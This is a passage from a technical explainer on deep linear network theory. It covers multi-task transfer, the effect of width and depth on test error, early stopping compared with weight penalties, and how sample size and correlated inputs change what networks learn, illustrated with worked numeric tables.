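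Suppose each teacher has one mode, with strengths s_A and s_B, and let q be the cosine of the angle between their input directions. The joint teacher stacks one matrix on top of the other. Its squared strengths are the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows

(s_A², q·s_A·s_B) and (q·s_A·s_B, s_B²)

Transfer depends on which input features the two tasks use, not on how the network has to respond to them. The tasks use separate outputs, so their output directions are always at right angles, and rotating one of them within its own 50 outputs changes neither the joint strengths nor the noise.

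The table shows how a task B of strength 6 affects two different tasks A. The values come from extending the overlap formula to the joint data, which have 100 outputs and an aspect ratio of 1. They leave out the noise modes, which would raise the last column by up to about 0.04.

| How the student learns task A | Error on A, strength 0.84 | Error on A, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.00 | 0.16 |
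| With B, input directions 90° apart | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| With B, 60° apart | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| With B, same input direction | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Task A, with strength 0.84, lies exactly at the detection threshold, but if B uses the same input direction, the student can learn that direction from B's strong signal. It then only has to estimate A's output direction, which it can do from how A's outputs respond along the known input direction. That response consists of a signal of length 0.84 and noise of length 0.71. The signal makes up 59 per cent of the response's squared length, so the error on A cannot fall below 0.41, however strong B is.

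A network can learn a task of strength 3 alone, but adding task B can make the result worse. When the tasks' input directions differ, joint training strengthens what the tasks share and weakens what distinguishes them. For two tasks of equal strength s, the joint strengths are s√(1 + q) and s√(1 − q). Two tasks of strength 3 at an angle of 60° (q = 0.5) become a shared mode of strength 3.67 and a difference mode of strength 2.12, which is much closer to the noise.

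The other cause is noise in task B, which tilts the output direction the student learns for B so that it partly overlaps with A's outputs. The error therefore rises from 0.16 to 0.22 even at 90°, where the tasks have nothing in common. In this example, B helps only if the two input directions are within about 21° of each other.

At a strength of 100, task A has an error of about 0.00015 on its own, so B has almost nothing to improve. Lampinen and Ganguli find that B's effect is tiny, and negative unless the alignment is very close. They report the same pattern for all three strengths in nonlinear networks whose teachers had four modes.

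### When transfer disappears or turns negative

The benefit in this model depends on early stopping. A fully trained student reproduces C exactly, and the part of C that belongs to task A is the same whether or not B is present. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove a more general version of this result for tasks with one output each. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the best fit to the training data can give each task the same solution it would get if trained alone. A narrower layer forces the tasks to share directions.

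Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, derive a condition that guarantees an auxiliary task will help in such a narrow linear network. The task weights must keep the shared signal well above the noise and limit what the narrow layer cuts off.

When the inputs are not white, a second task can hurt the first even if their input directions are similar. Wu and colleagues simulated two tasks whose teachers had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The second task helped the first when the inputs of both tasks varied most along the same directions. When the inputs varied most along different directions, the second task hurt the first until the second had many more examples.

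In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) train a deep linear network first on a source task with unlimited data and then on a target task with limited data. They argue for comparing the result with a network trained from scratch on the target, because a low error after transfer may still be higher than the error without it. Suppose the two tasks' input directions are 30° apart, the target outputs have no noise, and there are 0.9 target examples per input dimension. Retraining only the last layer gives an error of 0.25, while training from scratch gives 0.10. Tahir and colleagues list Lampinen and Ganguli among the papers that lack this baseline, but Lampinen and Ganguli's transfer benefit already includes the comparison with training from scratch.

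When all the weights continue training on the target task, the improvement over training from scratch is

(1 − γ)(2 cos θ − 1)

where γ is the number of target examples per input dimension, up to 1, and θ is the angle between the tasks. The source task helps below 60° and does harm above it. Once γ exceeds 1, the target data determine the final map and the source no longer matters. Tahir and colleagues also prove that two tasks can use the same features and still be arbitrarily far apart by standard measures of the distance between data sets, so such measures can be a poor guide to which tasks to combine.

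With limited source data, noise in the source task becomes a problem, as it does in joint training. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that the hidden layer then learns a mixture of the true source direction and a random one, so pretraining can raise the target error. In the extreme rich regime, the hidden layer keeps only this mixed direction, so a student that retrains only the last layer can't learn anything outside it.

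An auxiliary task can also help without early stopping or a narrow layer if training never settles. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) studies linear networks that see a new noisy example at every step, so their weights keep fluctuating around the teacher's. A second task that depends on the same input direction gives a second noisy measurement of the same signal, but it also makes each step larger, which increases the fluctuations. If both tasks are equally noisy, the main task's error falls by at most 17 per cent, which happens when the auxiliary task has 0.41 times the weight of the main one. When the two tasks are weighted equally, the two effects cancel.

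## Change the network's width and depth and see how the error moves

In the previous section, dividing the same signal among more modes raised the lowest test error from 0.09 to 1, with the network unchanged. Now we keep the task fixed and change the network's width and depth. If test error depends more on the task than on network size, these changes should affect the lowest error much less, as long as the network can represent the teacher's modes and starts from small weights.

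### Extra hidden units hold the weakest modes

A narrower network can already hold the strongest modes in the data, so extra width only makes room for weaker ones. When the teacher has only a few modes and they lie above the noise bulk, these weaker modes are all noise, and the network learns them last.

Lampinen and Ganguli's test error formula also covers narrow students, for which it includes only the strongest data modes, one per hidden unit. The table applies the formula to the running example, with two weight matrices and a starting strength of 0.001 for every mode.

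| Hidden width | Weights | Lowest test error | Test error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 450 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.084 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 0.085 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 0.085 | 0.93 |

When the width increases from 3 to 1,000, the number of weights grows 333-fold and the lowest error rises by 0.005. Adding hidden units beyond 50 does not change the error, because a map with 50 outputs has at most 50 modes.

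The last column shows why the claim depends on early stopping. A student with three hidden units can learn only three modes, so it ends with the three strongest data modes at full strength and no noise modes, which is the result of hard thresholding. With 10 hidden units, full training adds the seven strongest noise modes and raises the error to 0.37. Without early stopping, width strongly affects the error until the student is wide enough to learn every mode in the data.

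Width matters more when the signal is weak. If the teacher has only the mode of strength 2, the lowest error is 0.33 with one hidden unit and 0.41 with 50. At the best stopping time, t/τ = 1.71, the ten strongest noise modes add about 0.055 to the test error, and the other 39 add about 0.008. Most of the increase therefore comes from the first ten extra units, and widening the student from 11 to 50 units raises the error by less than 0.01.

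A smaller starting strength removes most of this added error. When ε is one millionth, the ten strongest noise modes add about 0.001 and the other 39 add about 0.00001, so the lowest error is 0.33 at either width.

Lampinen and Ganguli tested this using a one-mode teacher with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. They trained students of several widths from aligned and random starts. The lowest error was almost identical across widths and starts. The best stopping time did change for students with random starts, and narrower ones lagged further behind the aligned students. A narrow student starts with fewer random directions, so the span of those directions contains less of the teacher's direction, and the student has to turn further before it can learn the mode.

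Theorems on the symmetric student UUᵀ, introduced in the section on early stopping, support the same conclusion. The number of columns in U corresponds to the hidden width. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) proves that, on noise-free data, small enough starting weights make the test error as small as desired, however many columns U has. Lazy-regime theory gives no such guarantee because it requires larger starting weights.

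For noisy data, the bound of Ding and colleagues depends on the number of teacher modes. Earlier bounds for oversized students depended on the number of columns in U, even though they assumed a start close to the teacher. For a teacher with three modes and a student with 100 columns, replacing 100 with 3 makes the bound about 33 times smaller. The proof needs extremely small starting weights, which Ding and colleagues regard mainly as an artefact of the method. Their experiments used a starting scale of one millionth.

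### Extra matrices delay the best stopping time

Lampinen and Ganguli found that aligned and random students of the same depth had matching lowest errors, but they did not compare different depths. We can do that with the learning curves from the earlier section on depth. The table assumes an aligned start and keeps the hidden width at 50 and the starting strength at 0.001.

| Weight matrices | Weights | Best stopping time t/τ | Lowest error, teacher strengths 6, 4 and 2 | Lowest error, teacher strength 2 only |
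|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,500 | 1.71 | 0.085 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 4.05 | 0.080 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 6.66 | 0.080 | 0.33 |

Adding a third matrix hardly changes the error for the full example, but it noticeably lowers the error with the weak teacher because deeper networks separate the modes more cleanly. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), a study of how classification accuracy changes during training, also reports this cleaner separation for small starting weights.

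A student with two matrices reaches the same errors if it starts at one millionth, so a smaller start provides any benefit that extra depth does here. A random start would delay the deeper students further.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study depth in a different setting. They take a very wide network with one output, apply a single large gradient step, and then use the features of one hidden layer for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In hidden layer ℓ, the change in the matrix of similarities between training inputs is proportional to

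η² · ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6

where η is the learning rate. The change is 30 times as large in the fourth hidden layer as in the first.

This larger change lowers the test error only if the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the output depends on that direction strongly enough relative to the noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that with white inputs, no choice of layer or step size gives a lower test error than well-tuned ridge regression on the original features. Depth and learning rate affect the result only through the product above, so the first layer would give the same test error as the fourth with a learning rate about 5.5 times as high.

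### Networks too narrow for the task

The rows for widths 1 and 2 in the width table show the main exception to the claim. If the student has fewer hidden units than the teacher has modes, it must leave some modes out. Training keeps the strongest ones, since any other selection is a saddle point, and the error is at least the missing modes' share of the total squared strength. In the running example, the error is at least 4/56, or 0.07, without the mode of strength 2, and at least 20/56, or 0.36, without the mode of strength 4 as well.

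This exception matters because many data sets have a long tail of modes, whose strengths fall gradually as a power of their rank. Suppose the data contain no noise and the teacher's k-th strength is 6/k, giving 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. A student of width 10 leaves out 5.8 per cent of the squared strength, and a student of width 100 leaves out 0.6 per cent. No width is enough for the whole task, so every additional hidden unit lowers the error a little.

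Noise limits this benefit. At the running example's noise level, only modes stronger than about 1.48 are worth learning completely. The first four modes in this task exceed that threshold, the fourth only barely, so hidden units beyond the fourth bring almost no improvement. With less noise, more modes in the task's long tail become worth learning, so more hidden units are useful.

Worschech and Rosenow (2025), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, calculate the cost of cutting off a tail for inputs whose variances fall as l^(−(1+β)), where l is the rank of the input direction. If the student can learn only the first N of these directions, and N is well below the total, its final error is proportional to

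N^(−β)

They estimate β at about 0.3 for CIFAR-5M, a large collection of synthetic images resembling CIFAR10, so halving the error takes about ten times as many directions. When they tested the prediction on these images with outputs from an artificial teacher, the measured errors followed the theory.

N in this formula counts trainable input directions, not hidden units. Worschech and Rosenow's linear student has a single output, so one hidden unit is enough, and the error does not depend on the number of hidden units. With many outputs, a narrow hidden layer would cut off a tail of modes in the same way.

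### Wider networks can do better from random starts

The students in the tables start with the same small strength in every mode. Ordinary networks start from random weights that are often not small, and width then affects training even when the task needs only one hidden unit.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, derive the test error of such networks when the width N, the number of inputs D and the number of training examples P are all large. The network has one output. They split the error, apart from the noise in the outputs, into three parts:

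- the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks, each with its own random start and training set
- random variation due to limited width, with a factor of D/N
- random variation due to limited data, with a factor of D/P

A narrow network sends its inputs through a small number of random hidden units, which pass on some directions better than others. This unevenness adds error and slows training, but it averages out as the number of units grows.

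The effect of width also depends on how the starting weights and learning rate scale with it. In mean-field scaling, also known as µP, hidden features change by about the same amount at any width. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that wider networks then do better throughout training, and that the best learning rate stays about the same. In neural tangent kernel (NTK) scaling, features change less as width grows, so a wider network is lazier, can train more slowly, and has a higher best learning rate. Width alone therefore does not determine which of two networks will have the lower error after a given number of steps.

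Neither result contradicts the width table, where the student has no random part to average out. But they do show that the small starting weights matter, since larger random weights make the error depend on width again.

The benefit of size diminishes as networks grow. Bordelon and Pehlevan also study residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. When they divide the added part by the square root of the depth, the training curves approach a limit as depth increases. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) measures how quickly networks approach such a limit, using widths and depths of up to 12,288. The difference between a network's outputs and the estimated limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width roughly halves it. After the first few training steps, the difference also shrinks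 roughly as one over the depth, until most of what remains comes from limited width. These differences are in the outputs, but networks with nearly the same outputs must also have nearly the same test error.

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experiment with nonlinear networks of widths from 64 to 512. Their test errors approach that of the infinitely wide model.

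### Depth can speed up learning on hard tasks

The long tail also changes how depth affects training time. Watanabe and colleagues study a teacher with one output and inputs whose variances follow a power law. A number p describes the task's difficulty. The task is easy when p is above 1 and hard when p is below 1, because much of the teacher's weight then lies along input directions with little variance.

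With a single weight matrix, the error falls as t^(−p). For L matrices and a hard task, Watanabe and colleagues prove that after the initial plateau it falls as

t^(−pL / (1 + p(L−1)))

The table gives the values for p = 0.4.

| Weight matrices | Exponent | Increase in training time that cuts the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 316 times |
| 2 | 0.57 | 56 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 32 times |
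| 4 | 0.73 | 24 times |
| Limit of great depth | 1 | 10 times |

The reason is the growth equation for L matrices, in which a mode learns at a rate proportional to s^(2−2/L). Here the length of the whole weight vector replaces s. On a hard task, this length keeps growing as the network learns more of the tail, and each increase speeds up the learning of what remains. Adding matrices strengthens this effect by raising the power. On an easy task, the length soon levels off, so learning stops speeding up and the exponent is p at every depth.

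Bordelon and Pehlevan had predicted the same exponent on hard tasks, 2p/(1 + p), for every network with at least one hidden layer, so they expected no further gain from depth. Their exponent equals the new formula at two matrices. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the difference at other depths to one step in the earlier argument, which took a relation between weight growth and learning speed derived for two matrices and applied it to all depths. With more matrices, the speed depends on products across several layers. They add that the two analyses use different settings and are not directly comparable.

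In simulations, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the number of inputs grew, but they did so more slowly for deeper networks. Watanabe and colleagues also trained deep linear networks on a regression task made from CIFAR-5M, for which they estimated p at 0.48. The error fell faster in deeper networks, as the theory predicts for a hard task.

This analysis assumes unlimited, noise-free data, so the student never overfits and has no best stopping time. The result therefore describes how fast the student learns and doesn't show whether depth changes the lowest error on noisy data. Speed still matters when training has to end before the error reaches its minimum. On a hard task, a deeper network may then have a lower test error than a shallower one, if it has had time to leave its longer initial plateau.

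### When oversized students pick up more noise

A different result seems to contradict the claim directly. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, train students on a stream of noisy examples, using each example once. The teacher has M hidden units, the student has K, and both have one output. In one version, only the first matrix of the student trains, and all of its output weights stay at 1. For linear networks with little output noise, the final test error is

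ησ²K / (4 − 2ηK)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and η is the learning rate. At η = 0.05, the error is 0.056σ² for 4 hidden units and 0.33σ² for 16. One hidden unit would be enough for any linear teacher with one output, and each extra unit makes the result worse.

Goldt and colleagues attribute this to redundant weights that pick up fluctuations from the noise. But K appears in the formula only multiplied by η, which suggests that step size matters more than the number of weights. The student's overall map is the sum of its K weight vectors. A noisy example moves each vector by the same amount, so the sum moves K times as far. The group's earlier paper, *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019), confirms that setting η to 1/K makes the error σ²/2 at every width. The smaller steps require longer training and, because each example is used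 only once, more data.

Each training step changes the overall map by an amount proportional to the learning rate η times the sum of the squared output weights. This explains how the error depends on width in each version of the experiment.

| Output weights | Sum of their squares | Final error as K grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | K | Rises |
| Fixed at 1/K | 1/K | Falls |
| Trained from small values | Set by the size of the learned map | Stays constant |

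The version that trains both matrices is closest to the deep linear students in the rest of the theory. From small starting weights, the two layers grow together, and their final size depends on the teacher rather than on the number of units. Goldt and colleagues found in simulations that when both layers are trained, the final error of linear networks stays constant as width increases. A student with output weights fixed at 1/K reaches a lower error. Training both layers could in principle reach that solution, but from small random weights it does not.

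With output weights fixed at 1, larger linear students do worse even with early stopping. When Goldt and colleagues reused a limited training set, larger students still had higher final errors, and the lowest errors during training followed a similar trend. They used the same learning rate for all widths. A fair comparison between networks of different sizes therefore has to specify which layers train and how the learning rate changes with width.

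### What this means for bounds based on parameter count

In ordinary linear regression with white inputs, each fitted coefficient increases the squared error by the noise variance. In the running example, the noise variance is 0.01 per entry of C, and the teacher's squared strengths add up to 56. We can use these values to find which number of parameters gives the right test error.

| What is counted | Number | Predicted test error |
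|---|---|---|
| Free parameters of a 50 by 100 matrix with three modes | 441 | 0.079 |
| All entries of a 50 by 100 matrix | 5,000 | 0.89 |
| Weights of a student of width 50 | 7,500 | 1.3 |
| Weights of a student of width 1,000 | 150,000 | 27 |

The number of parameters in the teacher predicts almost exactly the lowest error that students with at least three hidden units reach (0.080 to 0.085). The number of entries in the whole matrix predicts the error of a fully trained student that can hold every mode. The number of weights in the student predicts neither error. Counting the teacher's parameters works only for modes well above the noise, because the student cannot recover the others at all.

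A bound that grows in proportion to the number of weights would rise 333-fold between widths 3 and 1,000, while the lowest error rises by only 0.005. A bound that ignores training time can't be tight either, because a student of width 50 has an error of 0.085 at its lowest point during training and 0.93 at the end. A tight bound for early-stopped networks would have to include the number of teacher modes and their strengths relative to the noise. Width would matter only by limiting how many of those modes the network can represent.

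Ding and colleagues' bound has part of this form, but it applies only to small starting weights and a suitable stopping time. More generally, Wendin and Altafini think arguments that training itself favours simple solutions hold only in a particular region of the space of possible weights, so they doubt that such arguments can serve as universal principles of generalisation. A bound that relies on the network learning the strongest structure first must therefore state how large the starting weights may be.

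## Check whether the inputs are few or correlated

The results so far assume that the inputs are white and that the number of training examples, P, equals the number of inputs, N. Most real data meet neither condition. The ratio P/N affects how much of the signal survives, and correlations between inputs affect what the network learns first.

### More or fewer examples with white inputs

When P is larger than N, the examples can't all be at right angles to one another, but they can still cover every input direction equally. Lampinen and Ganguli study this case in an appendix. The signal in the input-output correlation matrix C then grows by a factor of P/N. The noise grows only by √(P/N), because independent errors partly cancel. The effective signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

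s̄ · √(P/N)

and the earlier formulas hold with this value in place of s̄. Learning also needs fewer passes through the data, by a factor of about P/N, but each pass contains that many more examples.

In the running example, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 400 would halve the detection threshold from 0.84 to 0.42. The error of singular value shrinkage, the best method in the section on early stopping, would fall from 0.076 to 0.020.

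When P is smaller than N, the examples don't cover every input direction. The student can learn only the part of each teacher mode that lies in the directions they do cover, and for a random mode that part has length about √(P/N). Even without noise, the test error can't fall below 1 − P/N.

The table shows both cases for a teacher with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one mode of strength 2. The lowest errors don't include the effect of the noise modes that gradient descent would learn.

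| P/N | Lowest error without noise | Lowest error with noise | Error after full training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 6.3 |

With early stopping, more data always helps. Going from 100 examples to 400 cuts the error from 0.44 to 0.12. With full training, the error is highest when P equals N, because fewer examples bring less noise into the student and more examples average the noise out.

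Lampinen and Ganguli found the same pattern in simulations with 100 inputs. For P at or above N, the lowest errors for teachers of different strengths fell on a single curve when plotted against s̄√(P/N). Their printed formula for P below N appears to omit a factor of √(P/N) from the overlap. With no noise and P/N = 0.25, the formula would give an error of 0.25 after full training, but the training data contain no information about 75 per cent of the teacher's squared strength.

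Replacing the orthogonal inputs with random Gaussian ones of about the same length raised the lowest error only slightly. But after full training, random inputs can lead to much higher error than white ones.

### The error of each input direction

Random inputs are not white in a finite sample, even if every input has the same variance and is independent of the others. By chance, the examples extend further along some directions than others. Let λ be the sum of the examples' squared components along a direction, which is an eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix. For white inputs with P = N, every λ is 1. For random inputs of the same average length, the nonzero values spread between

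(1 − √(P/N))² and (1 + √(P/N))²

which is the Marchenko-Pastur law again, this time for the inputs instead of the noise. With P = N the range is 0 to 4. Even with 100 examples per input, λ still varies by about 20 per cent either side of its average.

Advani and Saxe (2017) work out the consequences in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. Their teacher has one output and random weights, and their basic student has a single weight matrix. They define the signal-to-noise ratio R as the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the output noise.

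Take one input direction, and let w̄ be the teacher's weight along it and w the student's. Gradient descent gives

τ dw/dt = λ(w̄ − w) + √λ · e

where e is a random number with the variance of the output noise. Each direction learns independently, at a speed set by its own λ. If the student starts at w₀, its remaining error is

w̄ − w = (w̄ − w₀)e^(−λt/τ) − (e/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ))

Now set the variance of the teacher's weights to 1 and call the variance of the starting weights v. The average squared error along the direction is

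(1 + v)e^(−2λt/τ) + (1 − e^(−λt/τ))² / (λR)

The first term is the signal the student has not yet learned, and it decays to zero. The second is the noise it has fitted, which grows from zero to 1/(λR). The test error is the average of this expression over all N directions. Advani and Saxe add a constant for the noise in the test outputs. The figures below exclude this constant unless stated.

The noise term is large when λ is small. If the examples barely extend along a direction, the student needs a large weight there to reproduce even a small error in the outputs, and that weight distorts its predictions on new inputs. The table gives the errors for R = 5 and starting weights of zero.

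| λ | Best stopping time t/τ | Error at that time | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 0.95 | 20 |

An unlearned direction has an error of 1, so learning it completely helps only if λR is greater than 1. The directions that do the most damage are also the slowest to learn. At t/τ = 3, the student has covered only 3 per cent of the distance along a direction with λ = 0.01, so early stopping avoids nearly all of the damage.

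The best time to stop training for one direction is (τ/λ)ln(1 + λR), which grows only logarithmically with the data quality R. For λ = 1, raising R from 5 to 50 increases this time from 1.8τ to 3.9τ.

### Why full training fails worst when P equals N

Averaging the final errors over the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the test error after full training:

- P < N: (1 + v)(1 − P/N) + P / (R(N − P))
- P > N: N / (R(P − N))

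Both expressions grow without limit as P approaches N. At that point there are just enough examples to determine every weight, but λ is close to zero in some directions, and the student fits noise along them with very large weights. With more examples, λ is well above zero in every direction. With fewer, λ is exactly zero in some directions, where the student learns nothing, and well above zero in the rest.

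The next table compares full training with the best stopping time and the best weight penalty, again for R = 5 and zero starting weights.

| P/N | Range of nonzero λ | Full training | Best stopping time | Best weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | no limit | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 5.83 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At P = N, the error is lowest at t/τ ≈ 3.1 and then grows roughly as the square root of training time, reaching about 1.3 at t/τ = 100 and 4.1 at 1,000. At P/N = 0.9 and 1.1, it levels off at about 2.

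Advani and Saxe checked the theory with 300 inputs, R = 5, and 150, 300 or 600 examples, running 20 trials for each number of examples. The training and test errors closely matched the predicted curves.

The running example has 100 inputs and 100 examples, so it sits exactly at the peak. Full training gives an error of 0.93 when the inputs are white, but if they were random, the average error from fitting noise would be infinite.

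The number of parameters matters here because a linear map with one output has one free coefficient per input. With 300 examples, a fully trained student is more likely to overfit if it has 300 inputs than if it has 150 or 600. This is consistent with the finding that hidden width hardly matters, because adding hidden units or matrices doesn't change the number of inputs.

The model also adds to the earlier explanation of why networks can memorise noisy outputs almost as quickly as clean ones. When P is below N, the last stage of training depends on the smallest nonzero λ, and its length grows only logarithmically with the noise. At P/N = 0.5, multiplying the noise variance by ten increases the time needed to reach a training error of 0.001 by about a third.

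### Directions without data stay frozen

If λ is zero for a direction, the equation for w has no terms left, so the student's weight in that direction stays at w₀ however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. When P is below N, they make up a fraction 1 − P/N of all directions. The published version of *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2020) points out that you can't see this in the individual weights, which typically all change. The frozen directions are combinations of inputs and appear only after rotating the weights to match the data.

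This is why small starting weights matter when data are scarce. With P/N = 0.5 and starting weights as large as the teacher's, the frozen half alone adds an error of 1, which more training can't remove. Predicting zero for every input would give the same error.

Advani and Saxe calculate how the lowest achievable error depends on the starting weights when the signal is strong. This error grows in proportion to 1 + v when P is below N and to √(1 + v) when P equals N, but it doesn't depend on v when P is above N. At P = N, no direction is completely frozen, but training has to stop while the slowest directions still depend on their starting values.

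For a deep linear network with one output and small starting weights, Advani and Saxe reduce the training equations to one number per input direction and a single number u shared by all of them. The whole effect of depth comes through u. It is small at first, which causes the initial plateau, and as it grows, learning speeds up in every direction that has data. In directions without data, the per-direction number stays at its starting value. The network's response there is that value times u, so it can still grow as the later layers grow, which is another reason to use small starting weights.

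Bordelon and Pehlevan extend the analysis to random starting weights that are not small. Their equations also cover training on a fresh batch at every step, with the batch size in place of P. As P/N, or batch size divided by N, increases, training approaches gradient descent on the true error.

The size of the starting weights does not always affect which solution a network reaches. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose second matrix starts at zero and whose first matrix starts with orthogonal weights of any size. The paper proves, without assuming white inputs, that when there are fewer examples than inputs, such a network always ends at the map with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. That map is zero along every direction without data. This happens because the second matrix learns only from directions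 the examples cover, and the orthogonal start keeps the hidden weights for those directions separate from the ones that don't change during training.

The size of the initial weights does affect the hidden layer. Suppose the final map has one output and norm 1. If the first matrix starts with all its singular values at 0.14, one grows to about 1.0 during training and the rest stay at 0.14. If they all start at 4.47, one grows to 4.48 and the rest stay at 4.47. The two networks compute the same function, but only the first has hidden features that reflect the task.

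### Early stopping against a weight penalty

Along each input direction, ridge regression learns a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of the weight that would fit the data exactly, where κ is the strength of its penalty on large weights. Early stopping learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λt/τ). Both methods learn almost all of that weight when λ is large and little of it when λ is small.

If the teacher's weights are random, with equal variance in all directions, the single penalty κ = 1/R gives every direction its best strength. If the weights and noise are also Gaussian, no method has a lower average error. Early stopping can't match this penalty exactly because the best stopping time differs between directions.

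Advani and Saxe find that the difference in error between early stopping and the penalty is below 3 per cent for R = 5 and largest near P = N. Their comparison includes the noise in the test outputs, which makes the relative gap smaller. Without that noise, the errors at P/N = 2 are 0.154 for early stopping and 0.148 for the penalty, a gap of about 4 per cent.

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, prove that under similar assumptions the gap never closes, except in trivial cases. They cite an earlier guarantee that the error at a suitable stopping time is at most 1.69 times that of the best penalty, which allows a much larger gap than the few per cent found here. They also show that when the best penalty is included in the objective, gradient descent's test error falls at every step, so there is no best stopping time.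 In their simulation, with 1,000 inputs and 500 examples, the usual late rise in test error disappeared.

These results depend on a teacher whose weights have no preferred direction, and Stark and Steinberger note that their main results fail if the teacher points along the direction of greatest input variance. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues drop this assumption in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025). They prove that for every linear regression task with a linear teacher and well-behaved inputs, early-stopped gradient descent has an error at most a constant factor larger than ridge regression's. But on some tasks, ridge regression's error falls more slowly than gradient descent's as the number of examples grows, even with the best penalty.

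For λ = 2, the two fractions above show that a penalty of 0.2 leaves 9 per cent of the weight unlearned, while stopping at t/τ = 1/0.2 = 5 leaves 0.005 per cent. If most of the signal lies along directions with large input variance, the penalty either shrinks that signal or has to be so weak that it lets in noise along other directions. The better method therefore depends on the task, but early stopping is never worse than the penalty by more than a constant factor.

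### Correlated inputs change the order of learning

So far, λ has varied only by chance. In most real data, inputs are correlated or have unequal variances, so λ differs between directions no matter how many examples there are. A teacher mode of strength s̄ along a direction with input variance λ then appears in the matrix C with strength λs̄, before noise, so C combines the teacher's strength with the input variance.

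With two weight matrices and an aligned start, the equation for the mode becomes

τ ds/dt = 2sλ(s̄ − s)

For example, suppose one input has variance 9 and a teacher weight of 0.5, another has variance 1 and a teacher weight of 3, and each affects a different output. The first accounts for 0.5² × 9 = 2.25 of the variance in the outputs and the second for 3² × 1 = 9, four times as much. But the first has a strength of 4.5 in C and the second has a strength of 3, so the network learns the first one sooner, at t/τ = 0.69 compared with 1.33 from a start of 0.001.

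A network with one matrix also learns the first input sooner, because input variance alone determines the order in which it learns. With two matrices, a strong enough teacher weight can make up for a low input variance.

Input variance also amplifies noise. Suppose one of the 100 inputs in the running example had nine times the variance of the others and the teacher ignored it. Noise alone would then create a mode of strength 2.37 in C, the same strength as the weakest teacher mode. Both would grow at the same rate early in training, so no stopping time would keep the teacher mode and avoid the noise mode. The noise bulk would no longer have a single edge that separates signal from noise.

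When inputs are correlated, the structure of the task includes the input variances and how they line up with the teacher. A practitioner can check for correlation by calculating the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix. If they differ widely, the network learns structure in order of its strength in C, which may not be the order of importance for the outputs.

### One dominant input direction

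*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) solves a simple case of correlated inputs. All input directions have variance 1 except one, which has variance 1 + g. The teacher has one output and a weight vector of length 1. The cosine of the angle between this vector and the dominant input direction is c. The student has two weight matrices and small random starting weights.

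With unlimited data, training has two phases. First, the student's weights grow along the input-output correlation, which is the teacher's vector stretched towards the dominant input direction. This growth follows the same S-shaped curve as with white inputs. Then they turn towards the teacher's actual vector. The speed of this turn depends mainly on the input variance along the direction the student still has to learn.

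In the main simulation, g is 20 and c is 0.3, so the teacher is 73° from the dominant direction, and the correlation is only 9° from it. In the first phase, the student therefore learns a direction about 64° from the teacher. This still removes about 70 per cent of the error, because inputs vary so much along the learned direction. The second phase removes the rest. If training stopped after the sharp drop in the first phase, the student would predict fairly well on similar inputs but rely mostly on the wrong direction.

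There is no second phase if g is 0, or if the teacher's vector is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the dominant direction, because the correlation then already points along the teacher's vector.

Watanabe and colleagues also calculate the final test error when there are fewer examples than inputs and no output noise. With r = P/N below 1, it is

(1 − r)[1 − c² + c²(1 + g)/(1 + gr)²]

The table gives values for three inputs per example.

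| Extra variance g | Cosine c | Test error | Test error divided by output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

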